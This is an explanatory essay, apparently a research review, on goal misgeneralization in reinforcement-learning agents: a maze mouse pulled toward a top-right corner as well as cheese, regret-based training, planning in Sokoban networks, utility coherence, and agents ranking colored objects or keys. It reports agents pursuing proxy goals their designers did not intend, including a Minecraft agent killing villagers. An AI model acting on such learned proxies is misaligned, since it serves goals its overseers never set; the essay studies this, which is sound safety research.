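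The network may also use information about distance for more than steering. The fully connected layer that responds most to nearby cheese also feeds the critic's estimate of future reward. Closer cheese means a slightly higher discounted reward, so training would have encouraged the network to encode distance even if the mouse's moves had not depended on it.

### Goals or directional habits

Some channels represent "up" and "right," and the corner exerts no steady pull in an open grid. These findings might suggest the third answer to TurnTrout's question, which is that the network contains a collection of directional habits that happened to bring the mouse to cheese in training, and the two goals exist only in observers' descriptions.

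The direction channels themselves are no evidence for this, because any agent that moves in four directions must at some point convert whatever it is pursuing into one of them, and the last layers are the natural place to do so. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Close to the network's output, four channels carry the agent's next move, one for each direction. Changing these channels could make the agent take a different move 99.7 percent of the time. Someone who examined only this part of the network might conclude that the whole network contained only pushes toward particular directions.

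Other channels in the Sokoban network, however, mark the routes along which the agent will later push the boxes. The network builds these routes forward from the boxes and backward from their targets. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other before the network outputs its next move. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. The maze network may be simpler, since it cannot repeat its layers, as the Sokoban network does three times per move, or carry a plan over to the next step. But direction channels near the output are clearly compatible with goals and planning earlier in the network.

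There is also direct evidence against a simple habit of going up and right. Moving one wall was enough to change channel 121 from high to low, so the channel depends on the route through the maze and doesn't just reflect a general preference for going up. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) tested one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks for such a preference. In a maze without cheese, the network chose up with a probability of more than 80 percent. When it was then given a choice between up and left, where left was a step closer to its goal, apparently the top-right corner, it chose left with a probability of 96 percent. A mouse with only a habit of going up and right would not have done that, though this was a single maze.

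Another of their tests bears on whether the mouse has a single objective. They placed the mouse in the top-right corner and the cheese at the bottom left. A mouse that valued both places and planned accordingly would head for the cheese, since it had nothing left to gain in the corner. Instead, the probability that it moved down was about 51 percent, and the probability that it moved left, toward the cheese, was less than 10 percent.

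The pull toward cheese therefore looks more like a goal than the pull toward the corner. It follows the cheese, or an edited activation that stands for cheese, to many parts of the maze, and it works in open space if the cheese is close enough. The pull toward the corner can send the mouse left when the route requires it, but it seems to need walls, so "goal" may be a fair description of the pull toward cheese but too generous for the pull toward the corner. The direction channels could also be peculiar to these mazes. The generator lays out walls in a regular pattern, so on many squares the mouse can move only vertically or only horizontally, and the 2023 author wondered whether less regular mazes would produce a clear "up" channel.

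Neither project explains why components that pointed to the cheese in training point to the corner when the cheese is far away. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* offers an explanation, explicitly as a wild guess. The mouse may have learned to go to the top right first and to the cheese only later, and training may have stopped once the mouse succeeded every time, before the older tendency had disappeared. Hubinger and colleagues likewise expected proxies to develop before the training goal. The guess could be tested on copies of the network saved during training. If it is right, the earliest competent copies should head for the top right even in mazes where the finished network goes to the cheese.

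## Whether different training or greater capability leaves one goal

If the pull toward the corner is left over from early in training, better training or a more capable network might remove it and leave a mouse that just finds cheese. Max H, a commenter on the team's regressions, raised this objection with Turner in 2023. Max H thought the 5×5 network was too weak to reveal much about how smarter agents decide. A stronger network might learn an explicit path-finding algorithm such as Dijkstra's or A*, which search outward from a starting point and track the shortest route to each place. It would then reach the cheese more often, perhaps after a sudden jump in performance. Max H predicted that as agents improved, "cheese-finder" would become a simpler and more accurate description than a list of shards, and that this would happen at or below human-level ability.

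Turner replied that the network was already strong enough for its task, since it reached the cheese in nearly every training episode. A smaller network with a quarter as many channels in each layer did too. A convolutional layer has weights for every pair of incoming and outgoing channels, so quartering the channels leaves about a sixteenth of the weights. The original network therefore has much more capacity than its training mazes require. Ulisse Mini also trained new networks with the original architecture and found that they behaved similarly, so the mixture of pulls is not peculiar to one training run.

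This answers only part of the objection. Turner mentioned that the smaller network succeeded in training but didn't say where it went when the cheese was far from the corner. The retrained networks had the same architecture as the original. Another commenter blamed the simplicity of the training task more than the size of the network, and only different training can test that.

### Training on larger regions

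The networks trained on regions from 1×1 to 15×15 come closest to such a test. Mini and colleagues report that the 1×1 and 2×2 networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares at all. The 5×5 network reached the cheese in about 70 percent of test mazes. Max H guessed that the figure for the 15×15 network would be above 95 percent, and Turner, who had the plot of success rates from Langosco and colleagues, called this a nice prediction. Turner had still found a few runs in which the 15×15 mouse missed the cheese, and remembered it going up and to the right.

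Max H conceded that 95 percent would not mean much as a test of generalization. A 15×15 region covers every square of any maze up to that size and 36 percent of the largest mazes, while a 5×5 region covers only 4 percent. As the region grows, fewer test mazes have cheese in an unfamiliar place, so success would rise even if the networks were no better at handling unfamiliar places. Separating the two effects would require scoring each network only on mazes with cheese outside its own training region.

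The regressions give a better idea of whether the kind of behavior changes. Mini and colleagues fitted regressions with the same three distances for 13 of the networks, using about 550 mazes for each. *P* and *S* are the path and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese, and *K* is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner.

| Training region | *P* | *S* | *K* |
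|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −0.681 | 0.000 | −1.935 |
| 4×4 | −0.276 | −0.476 | −1.438 |
| 5×5 | −0.348 | −0.745 | −1.278 |
| 6×6 | −1.606 | −0.324 | −1.361 |
| 7×7 | −1.087 | −0.208 | −1.670 |
| 8×8 | −0.759 | −0.606 | −1.833 |
| 9×9 | −0.933 | −0.112 | −1.943 |
| 10×10 | −1.051 | −0.040 | −2.075 |
| 11×11 | −1.102 | 0.000 | −1.212 |
| 12×12 | −0.860 | 0.000 | −1.732 |
| 13×13 | −1.002 | −0.045 | −2.286 |
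| 14×14 | −0.743 | 0.150 | −1.394 |
| 15×15 | −0.663 | −0.402 | −1.726 |

*K* is negative for every network, and on average it is no closer to zero for the seven larger training regions (−1.77) than for the six smaller ones (−1.59). *P* is also negative for every network, while *S* is zero for three and positive for one. Larger training regions made misses rarer, but the remaining misses still depended on how far the cheese was from the corner. A fixed-value mouse whose corner had only lost some of its value should not show this pattern.

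The individual numbers are rough. For the 5×5 network, *S* has a larger coefficient than *P* here, but the order was reversed in the earlier regression on ten times as many mazes. The regressions for the largest regions also include few failures. If the 15×15 mouse misses the cheese in 5 percent of its mazes, its row depends on about 28 misses. Only large mazes have squares outside a large training region, so *K* is harder to separate from maze size for these networks than for the 5×5 one.

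Max H proposed a different change, putting the cheese in either of two 5×5 regions at the top right and bottom right. Max H expected the resulting mouse to reach the cheese in well over 69 percent of test mazes and to do better than the 6×6 network, even with two 4×4 regions. Two 4×4 regions contain 32 squares, fewer than the 36 in a 6×6 region, so better performance with the 4×4 regions would show that variety of location matters more than area. Turner made no firm prediction about the success rate, but expected a mouse that missed the cheese to end up far to the right and either high or low. Turner leaned toward thinking that a general tendency to go right was more likely than separate pulls toward two corners.

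Max H and Turner agreed more about a third arrangement, which restricted the cheese to 25 squares scattered over the whole maze. Max H expected a nearly pure cheese-finder, and Turner saw a good chance of something closer to a cheese shard that works everywhere. So Turner claimed only that many slight changes to the training procedure would leave a strong location proxy, not that every procedure would.

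### The DreamerV3 proposal

Max H also suggested training on the same mazes with a different algorithm, DreamerV3. It trains a world model, which learns to predict what will happen next, alongside a critic and an actor. The actor chooses moves from the world model's internal state. The trained agent does not run a tree search over possible futures, but its world model has a memory, which the maze network lacks.

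Max H and Turner both expected DreamerV3 to learn the training mazes faster. Max H gave a 50 percent chance that a medium or large version would reach the cheese in more than 90 percent of test mazes, and a 20 percent chance that it would do so in more than 99 percent. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by a result above 90 percent and very surprised by one above 99 percent. Turner also thought the cheese vector and retargeting would probably work again if the policy network had the same design. Their forecasts of the agent's behavior differed less than their theories did, since even Max H thought it unlikely that the agent would reach the cheese almost every time.

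Max H offered a bet or a small bounty to anyone who ran the test, but nobody appears to have published a result. Running it would take little work, because the code for both DreamerV3 and the mazes is public.

A low score would count against the idea that a more modern algorithm is enough to remove the mixture. A high score would be harder to interpret. The world model would learn about reward only from mazes with cheese near the top right, so it could learn to predict reward for reaching cheese anywhere or only in that area. And a mouse that nearly always reaches the cheese could have one goal, or a strong pull toward cheese and a weak one toward the corner. Max H expected the three distances to stop predicting much once success was high. He was also curious whether the two agents would fail in the same mazes and end up in the same places, which would be more informative than the success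 rate.

### Choosing training mazes by regret

The most systematic attempt to train the location proxy away is the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Their method looks for mazes in which the agent does much worse than it could. The regret of a policy π in a maze θ is the gap between the best achievable return and the return the policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected discounted reward. In their mazes, reaching the cheese is worth 1 and each step multiplies later reward by 0.999. With cheese 20 steps away, the best return is 0.999^19, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and never gets the cheese has a return of 0, so its regret is 0.98. If 1 percent of training mazes are like this and the mouse is perfect in the rest, its average regret is about 0.01, so ordinary training has little to correct. An adversary could raise the average to 0.98 by choosing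 only mazes like this one.

Minimax regret training looks for the policy that does best against such an adversary:

π\* = argmin_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

where Λ is any distribution of mazes the adversary could pick. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible score on this criterion is also within ε of the best possible return on every distribution of mazes in the space. The proof is short. The agent sees the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in all mazes at once and has zero regret everywhere. A policy within ε of that one has a regret of at most ε even on the adversary's favorite mazes, and therefore on any others.

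The guarantee holds even if no one knows in advance what the proxy is, but it requires a perfect adversary, a way to generate the mazes that matter, and a correct reward in those mazes.

The adversary has to maximize regret because one that minimized return would choose unsolvable mazes. When walls cut off the cheese, every policy gets zero return, so regret is also zero and the mouse has nothing to learn. When a return-minimizing adversary was tried in the corner mazes, about 80 percent of the mazes it kept were unsolvable under most training mixtures, and the resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

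The adversary keeps a store of 4,096 mazes. The simpler of the two methods, a form of prioritized level replay, alternates between estimating the regret of new mazes and training the mouse on stored ones, and it keeps the mazes with the highest regret. Mazes where the cheese is away from the corner stay in the store if the mouse ignores it, and the mouse then trains on them far more often than it would by chance. Once it learns to get the cheese, their regret falls and other mazes replace them. The second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored mazes, so one useful maze can produce many similar ones.

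They tested these methods in three environments on 13×13 grids. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and reaching the dish is the proxy goal. The agent's input marks the dish six times and the cheese only once, to make the dish easier to learn. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests brings reward. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for themselves wastes time collecting more than it can use.

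The experiments varied the share of distinguishing mazes, in which the proxy and the true goal differ, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

| Environment | Share that ordinary training needed | Results with regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Worked at lower shares than ordinary training |
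| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL worked at every share tested if given exact regret, but did worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

Langosco and colleagues found that randomly placing the coin in 2 percent of levels greatly improved their platform-game agent. The corner mazes show that such a small share is not always enough. More training does not make up for a small share either. In the dish mazes, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

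The best version, ACCEL with an algorithm that calculated each maze's exact regret, worked in all three environments even when only 1 maze in 100,000 was distinguishing. Under the published settings for the corner mazes, about 16 of the roughly 1.6 million newly drawn mazes would have been distinguishing, so nearly all the useful practice must have come from edited copies.

Regret-based training failed in two main ways. First, the adversary could not find enough distinguishing mazes. When the share of distinguishing mazes is zero, prioritized replay has none to keep, and neither does ACCEL if its edits never move the cheese away from the corner. ACCEL worked even at a share of zero when its edits could move the cheese anywhere. The method therefore needs some source of distinguishing mazes, but even a very poor source can be enough.

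The second problem was estimating regret. Outside a simple maze, it is usually impossible to calculate the best possible return, so the practical version substitutes the highest return the agent has achieved in that maze. In the keys-and-chests mazes this was often too low, because the mouse seldom does well by luck where chests are rare. The adversary's estimates of regret were therefore low in exactly the mazes the mouse needed. This affected ACCEL more than simple replay, because ACCEL's edits could take it further in the wrong direction.

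These results partly support Max H, because a change in training can produce a mouse that goes to cheese almost everywhere. They don't show that such a mouse has one goal, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured returns and did not examine the networks' internals. The mouse could still have a pull toward the corner that is always weaker than its pull toward cheese. Removing the cheese from the test mazes would help reveal this, because a mouse with no interest in the corner should have no reason to go there.

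Their maps of individual agents hint that agents don't simply switch from one goal to another. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed and put the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn. With better methods or more distinguishing mazes, the agent reached the cheese in more positions, but some agents still had blind spots where they failed. If training extends a goal place by place, that fits shard theory fairly well. However, each map comes from one network and one wall layout, and a mouse with a single goal would also have blind spots if it found certain routes hard.

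### Networks that learn to plan

Turner thought that a network like the maze agent would need a considerably different architecture to learn an explicit path-finding algorithm, because search is awkward to represent in deep convolutional networks. Later work on Sokoban, a game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, shows how much changing the architecture can achieve.

The Sokoban agents are also convolutional, but they are recurrent, with the repeated layers and memory that the maze network lacks. Their training is model-free, meaning it does not explicitly teach them to predict the results of their actions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes its results as the first evidence from a network's internals, rather than its behavior, that a model-free agent can learn to plan.

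In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used the network's activations to predict the direction of a box's future moves up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 percent accuracy. Editing these activations changed the box's direction as intended about half the time, or 82.5 percent of the time when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Giving the network six extra rounds of computation before the first move raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 percent. The agent also learned to pace in circles before irreversible moves, which gave it more time to compute, and its plan changed 60 percent faster while it paced.

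Whether this is search depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. In 2024 they found strong evidence that the network forms a plan, but no evidence that it considers several plans at once or assigns a value to each. They concluded with low confidence that it did not search. They also reported a plan that affects behavior in a convolutional network without recurrence, which is closer to the maze agent. This doesn't refute Turner's doubt, which concerned search, but it shows that a network of this type can represent more than its next move.

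The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found something closer to search, since the network holds conflicting routes side by side until one prevails. Some of the network's filters extend a route one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, the same filters carry negative values back from it, erasing the last part of the route so that another can replace it. Clearing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for 37 other channels. When the researchers made the route-extending filters 1.4 times stronger, an agent trained on 10×10 grids solved a 40×40 level.

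The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer because they regard the strength of a route's activations as a learned value function. But this value doesn't match the training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each step, so longer routes should have been worth less, yet the activations don't reflect length at all. The agent prefers short routes because they usually connect a box to its target first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. The network therefore has no single number that combines all its preferences, since one comes from the activations and another from the timing of the process that builds the routes. It is debatable whether the network counts as a mesa-optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective.

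The Sokoban results make a more capable maze agent easier to imagine, but planning does not imply a single objective. A Sokoban agent always has the same task, so these experiments cannot show how a planner would choose between two kinds of target. Suppose a maze network built routes from both the cheese and the corner and followed whichever reached the mouse first. It would behave much like the fixed-value model, preferring whichever target was closer by path. If the starting strength of the cheese route instead depended on how near the cheese was to the top right, the same planner would behave as shard theory predicts. This fits Turner's view that an agent made of shards can still plan.

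### Whether capable agents must have one utility function

Max H's prediction rests on a more general argument that capable agents tend toward a single utility function, which ranks all outcomes on one scale. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, but less money. Training, competition or the agent's own reflection should remove such circular preferences. If the agent's preferences are also complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two outcomes or is indifferent between them, and meet two further conditions on gambles, a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that it acts as if it maximized the expected value of one utility function.

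The weak point in the argument for a single goal is its assumption that preferences are complete. John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a committee whose members can each veto a change has no single utility function, yet cannot be led through a series of swaps that leaves it worse off, because it accepts a swap only if no member loses by it. A mouse with a cheese shard and a corner shard could be such a committee. But Wentworth and David Lorell later argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that the members would do better to make a deal.

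The mouse can illustrate their point. Suppose that in one maze it is heading for the corner, and if it switched to the cheese, the cheese shard would gain 10 and the corner shard would lose 2. In another maze it is heading for the cheese, and if it switched to the corner, the corner shard would gain 10 and the cheese shard would lose 2. If either shard can veto a switch, neither switch happens. If they agree in advance to both switches, each shard gains 8 overall, and the mouse acts as if it maximized the sum of their values. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore be safe from exploitation and still miss gains that all its parts would share, which gives the parts a reason to merge.

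The maze network's shards, if it has them, cannot make such deals because they have no memory and no way to make binding commitments. Training is the only process that could merge them, and it acts only on reward lost in training mazes, where the two pulls rarely lose the mouse much. Regret-based training changes this by finding mazes where the mixture loses a lot of reward. The argument for a single utility function therefore gives a reason to expect coherence in situations where inconsistency has lowered an agent's reward, and much less reason elsewhere.

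Max H and Turner also disagreed about language models, and Turner offered to bet that shards would describe even GPT-4 better than a single objective. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) later tested whether such models become more coherent as they grow. They asked models of many sizes to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models answered more consistently, with fewer cycles, and a single utility function fitted their answers better. This is evidence for Max H's side, although forced choices hide the kind of incompleteness that Wentworth described, because the model cannot leave two outcomes unranked.

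*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) ran models on the same tasks repeatedly and divided their errors into a consistent part, which a wrong goal would produce, and a part that varied from run to run. The longer the models reasoned and acted, the larger the varying part became. Larger models were more consistent in some settings and less so in others. Max H's prediction was about how agents act, and a model can rank described outcomes consistently but still act inconsistently over a long task.

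## Maze agents that choose among several objects

A maze experiment can test whether an agent ranks its options consistently when it acts, not just when it answers questions. The 5×5 network is hard to test this way because it chooses between an object and a place, and its pull toward the place seems to depend on the walls. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by making agents choose between objects that can appear anywhere. Apart from the effect of distance, an agent with one objective should favor the same object in every maze, while an agent with several situational motivations might favor different objects in different mazes.

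### Color, shape and luck

In an early experiment of this kind, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, the agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach it. The agent seemed to have learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

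This may have been partly because the lines were hard to see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the image to the 64×64 pixels the agent receives made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20 percent of the time. They drew clearer objects, reduced the mazes to 5×5 squares and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most of the first 100 still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

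The explanation is that an image stores red, green and blue values separately, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line from either the red or the green values alone, and an agent that relies on green may hardly notice a red line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial parameters and its training mazes. With black backgrounds, an agent's preference for a green line over a red one explained 56 percent of the variation in its preference for the gem over the red line. Something else must explain the rest. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have responded to shape too.

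Ramanauskas and Şimşek also measured how often an agent reaches an object by accident. They put an invisible object in the maze along with the yellow line, and the agents stepped on the invisible object first about 20 percent of the time. In mazes like these, an agent with no interest in the second object would still seem to choose it in about one run in five.

### One score per object

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a single ranking could summarize an agent's choices across many objects. They used 8×8 mazes in which each square had a 20 percent chance of being a wall, and placed the agent and the objects on random free squares. Reaching the goal object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. The episode also ended if the agent hadn't reached an object after 200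 steps.

The twelve goal objects were crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings, each in red, blue and black. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made copies of these agents and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in all.

For the tests, the researchers added green and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes, and they recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

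They summarized the results with Elo scores, which chess organizations use to rate players. Each object *A* gets a score *V*_A for a given agent, and the predicted probability that the agent picks *A* over *B* is

*P*(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B)/400))

Suppose that for some agent a red cross scores 250, a blue cross scores 50, and a blue ring scores −150. Each 200-point difference multiplies the odds by about 3.16, so the agent should pick the red cross over the blue cross in 76 percent of the runs in which it reaches either, and the blue cross over the ring in 76 percent as well. Two such differences multiply the odds by 10, so the agent should pick the red cross over the ring in 91 percent. An agent would break this rule if its preferences ran in a circle, or if it picked the red cross over the ring in much more or much less than 91 percent of runs.

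Reaching neither object has a score of zero. Most objects had negative scores, since the agents generally did not pursue most of them.

Brown and Young tested the scores by fitting them to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicting the remaining quarter. The predictions matched the agent's favored object in 89.7 percent of the held-out pairs, averaged over 298 agents and excluding near-ties, where the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points. The 298 agents include another 190 that they trained with an unrewarded second object in some mazes. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 points on average. Some of that error is noise, because the observed rate for an evenly matched pair over 100 runs would differ from its true value by about 4 points on average.

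Nothing in training required this much consistency, because the agents only ever had one rewarded object in a maze.

### What shapes the ranking

Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with a given color or shape to see which features mattered. Among the one-stage agents, shape generally mattered more than color, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, so whether shape or color matters more depends on the particular shape and color. Black had the weakest effect, probably because the walls were black too.

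The images were very different from those in the yellow gem experiment, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Each square in Brown and Young's mazes was 16 pixels wide, while the squares in the older mazes were less than three pixels wide. An agent can use shape as a guide only if the image shows it clearly. Each of the three bright colors also used only one color channel, so an agent could not choose between channels as it can with yellow.

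In two-stage agents, the first goal usually left a preference that lasted after training on the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross valued crosses but continued to prefer blue objects and diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in agents whose first goal lacked them.

The first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. When the goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned much less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross preferred red more strongly but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists have found the same effect, called blocking, in animals. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a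 tone that later accompanies the light.

Persistence is expected if reward builds up tendencies and later training removes only those that reduce reward. The blue diamond was absent from the second stage, so a leftover attraction to it did not reduce the agent's reward. This makes it more plausible that the 5×5 network's location proxy is also left over from early training. The cases differ, however, because the 5×5 network's task never changed and the location proxy could still earn reward throughout training. Persistence is also compatible with a single objective that assigns value to both blue diamonds and crosses.

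### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences using only a description of its training. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8-million-parameter network with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. These numbers are called latent variables because no one observes them directly.

The method describes an object by a list *φ* with ten entries, one for each of the four colors and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 elsewhere. If *w* stands for the ten latent variables, the object's value is

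*v* = *φ* · *Sw*

where *S* is a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. It controls how quickly the simulated agent learns about each feature, and how much learning about one feature spills over to another. When the agent can choose between objects *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that it reaches *a* is

*p*(*a*) = e^(*v*_a) / (e^(*v*_a) + e^(*v*_b) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator represents reaching neither.

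The simulated training begins with the same initial value for all ten latent variables. In mazes with only the goal object, the probability *p* of reaching it depends on the goal's value alone. The simulation takes 100 steps, each of which changes *w* in the direction that most increases

*J* = *p* + τ*h*(*p*)

where *h*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). The function *h* is largest when *p* is one half, so the second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming completely reliable. The changes stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. For a two-stage agent, the second round of training starts with the latent variables that the first one left behind.

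To measure the fit, Brown and Young compared the predicted probabilities *p*_k of the three possible outcomes with the observed rates *q*_k, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ_k *q*_k ln(*q*_k / *p*_k)

The divergence is zero when a prediction is perfect. They adjusted *S*, τ and the initial value to minimize the average divergence. All 298 agents share these parameters, which total 57 numbers.

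In the published fit, τ is 0.698, so training raises the value of any goal to about 1.43, which gives the agent an 81 percent chance of reaching it when no other object is present. Training on a red cross alone leaves red with a value of −0.19 and the cross shape with 1.63, which add up to about 1.43. If that agent then chooses between a blue cross and a red diamond, the predicted probabilities are 56 percent for the blue cross, 12 percent for the red diamond and 32 percent for neither.

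If the agent trains on a red diamond first, the value of red rises to 0.67. When training on the red cross then begins, the cross's total value is −0.04, compared with −1.38 in a new agent, so the second stage has to raise it only about half as much. That stage ends with red at 1.15 and the cross shape at just 0.28. The simulation reproduces blocking without a special rule for it because training stops once the goal is valuable enough, whichever feature supplies the value.

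The table compares the full method with simpler or altered versions. The last column gives the average divergence for two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents.

| Method | All agents | One-stage to two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, without spillover | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| No spillover between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
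| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first training stage makes the predictions much worse, which confirms that earlier goals matter. Ignoring the order of the stages makes little difference, so what an agent trained on mattered more than the order in which it did so.

Fitting separate scores for every agent and object, rather than predicting them from training, gives a divergence of 0.092. The full method therefore achieves about 79 percent of the improvement over equal probabilities that is possible with any fixed set of scores. It did almost as well on training histories left out of the fitting, with a divergence of 0.153. It picked the favored object in 79 percent of pairs that were not near-ties, counting only runs in which the agent reached an object.

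### What a stable ranking shows

Each rate is an average over 100 mazes, so an agent with a stable ranking could still make choices that depend on the situation. Suppose one agent has a 70 percent chance of picking the red cross over the blue ring in every maze. Another always picks the cross if it is within six steps and otherwise always picks the ring, and the cross is that close in 70 of the 100 mazes. Both agents pick the cross at a rate of 70 percent, which puts it 147 Elo points above the ring. In their appendices, Brown and Young break the scores down by color, shape and training history, but not by the objects' positions or their distances from the agent.

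The ranking does rule out some situational agents. Suppose an agent ranks three objects in the order *A*, *B*, *C* in a third of mazes, *B*, *C*, *A* in another third, and *C*, *A*, *B* in the rest. Over all mazes, it picks *A* over *B*, *B* over *C*, and *C* over *A*, each two thirds of the time. No set of scores can describe that cycle. If situations often reversed the agents' preferences in this way, the scores could not have predicted nearly nine out of ten held-out pairs.

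But they could have done so if the situation affected every object's pull in the same way. Suppose that any object loses half its pull when it is far from the agent. Because the objects land on random squares, each is the nearer one equally often, and the effect on the ranking averages out. Shard theory gives no reason to expect anything more complicated here. The goal object appeared all over the maze in training, so reward could not tie its pull to a particular region the way it did for the 5×5 network. Both descriptions therefore predict a fairly stable ranking, so finding one does little to decide between them.

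Both accounts can also explain which objects rank highest. An agent whose single objective is to reach a red cross, but which recognizes objects imprecisely, would approach other objects to the extent that they look like red crosses. An agent that had learned separate pulls toward red and toward crosses would rank the objects in much the same order.

A more informative test would keep the pair of objects fixed, record each maze separately and check whether path distance is the only distance that affects the choice, as the fixed-value model predicts. Brown and Young's mazes are not ideal for this because they have so few walls that the path distance and the straight-line distance are usually similar. Mazes with long corridors would separate the two distances better.

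The ranking also describes only one network, which may not be typical of networks trained the same way. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, while Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone could reverse a preference. *MultiSTEVE-1s*, a collection of 140 similarly trained agents that play Minecraft, shows that this can happen in larger networks too. The original agent sometimes killed villagers standing under leaves, apparently mistaking them for tree trunks. In one setting, one of the new agents killed villagers less than 5 percent of the time and another nearly 50 percent, although all the agents were about equally good at familiar tasks. Agents that differed by one bit in one parameter at the start of training behaved almost as differently as agents with completely different seeds.

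Brown and Young trained one seed for each training history, and they argue that having many related histories partly makes up for this. That is reasonable for their averages, and the success of the 57 shared numbers shows that luck did not determine most of the preferences. Having many histories helps less with individual cases, such as the agent trained on a red diamond.

### An agent that takes the keys in order

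The second study examines the internals of an agent with several targets. In Heist, one of the Procgen games by Cobbe and colleagues, a gem is hidden in a maze behind locks of up to three colors, each opened by a key of the same color. For a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, a student trained a network on a version in which the agent had to collect blue, green and red keys in that order before it could reach the gem. The network had 5 convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the cheese-maze agent. It trained for about 800 million steps and mastered the game.

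The student then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93 percent of the time. Langosco and colleagues had found something similar in their keys-and-chests game. When keys outnumbered chests, their agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

An agent that valued only the gem, and recognized that there were no locks, would not behave this way. A single objective that valued the blue key most, then the green key, the red key and the gem, would explain the behavior. So would separate motivations, each of which becomes active once the previous object is gone. As with the colored shapes, a stable order is consistent with either one objective or several motivations.

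Certain channels in the 5×5 network track the cheese, so the student tested whether the Heist network has separate channels for each key and for the gem. The student ran the agent along one route in a T-shaped maze, with each of the four objects in turn at the end, and recorded the activations at each step. The same channels responded to all four objects. Their average activations rose and fell in nearly the same pattern along the route, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the third and fourth convolutional layers, but at a different level for each object.

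These activation levels seem to reflect how much of the game remains. Activations were strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and rose to nearly zero around each object once the agent had collected it. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end.

If the rest of the network uses the activation level to select the next object, changing that level should change the target. The student added the same number to every activation in a layer and put the agent back in the cross-shaped maze. With 4.8 added in the fourth convolutional layer, the agent took the green key first 94 percent of the time. This fits the idea that higher activations resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone. But a shift of −5.8 made the agent take the red key first 52 percent of the time, although lower activations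 should resemble an earlier stage. The student suggested that some kind of wraparound effect might explain this, and noted that it was hard to predict which shift would lead to which object.

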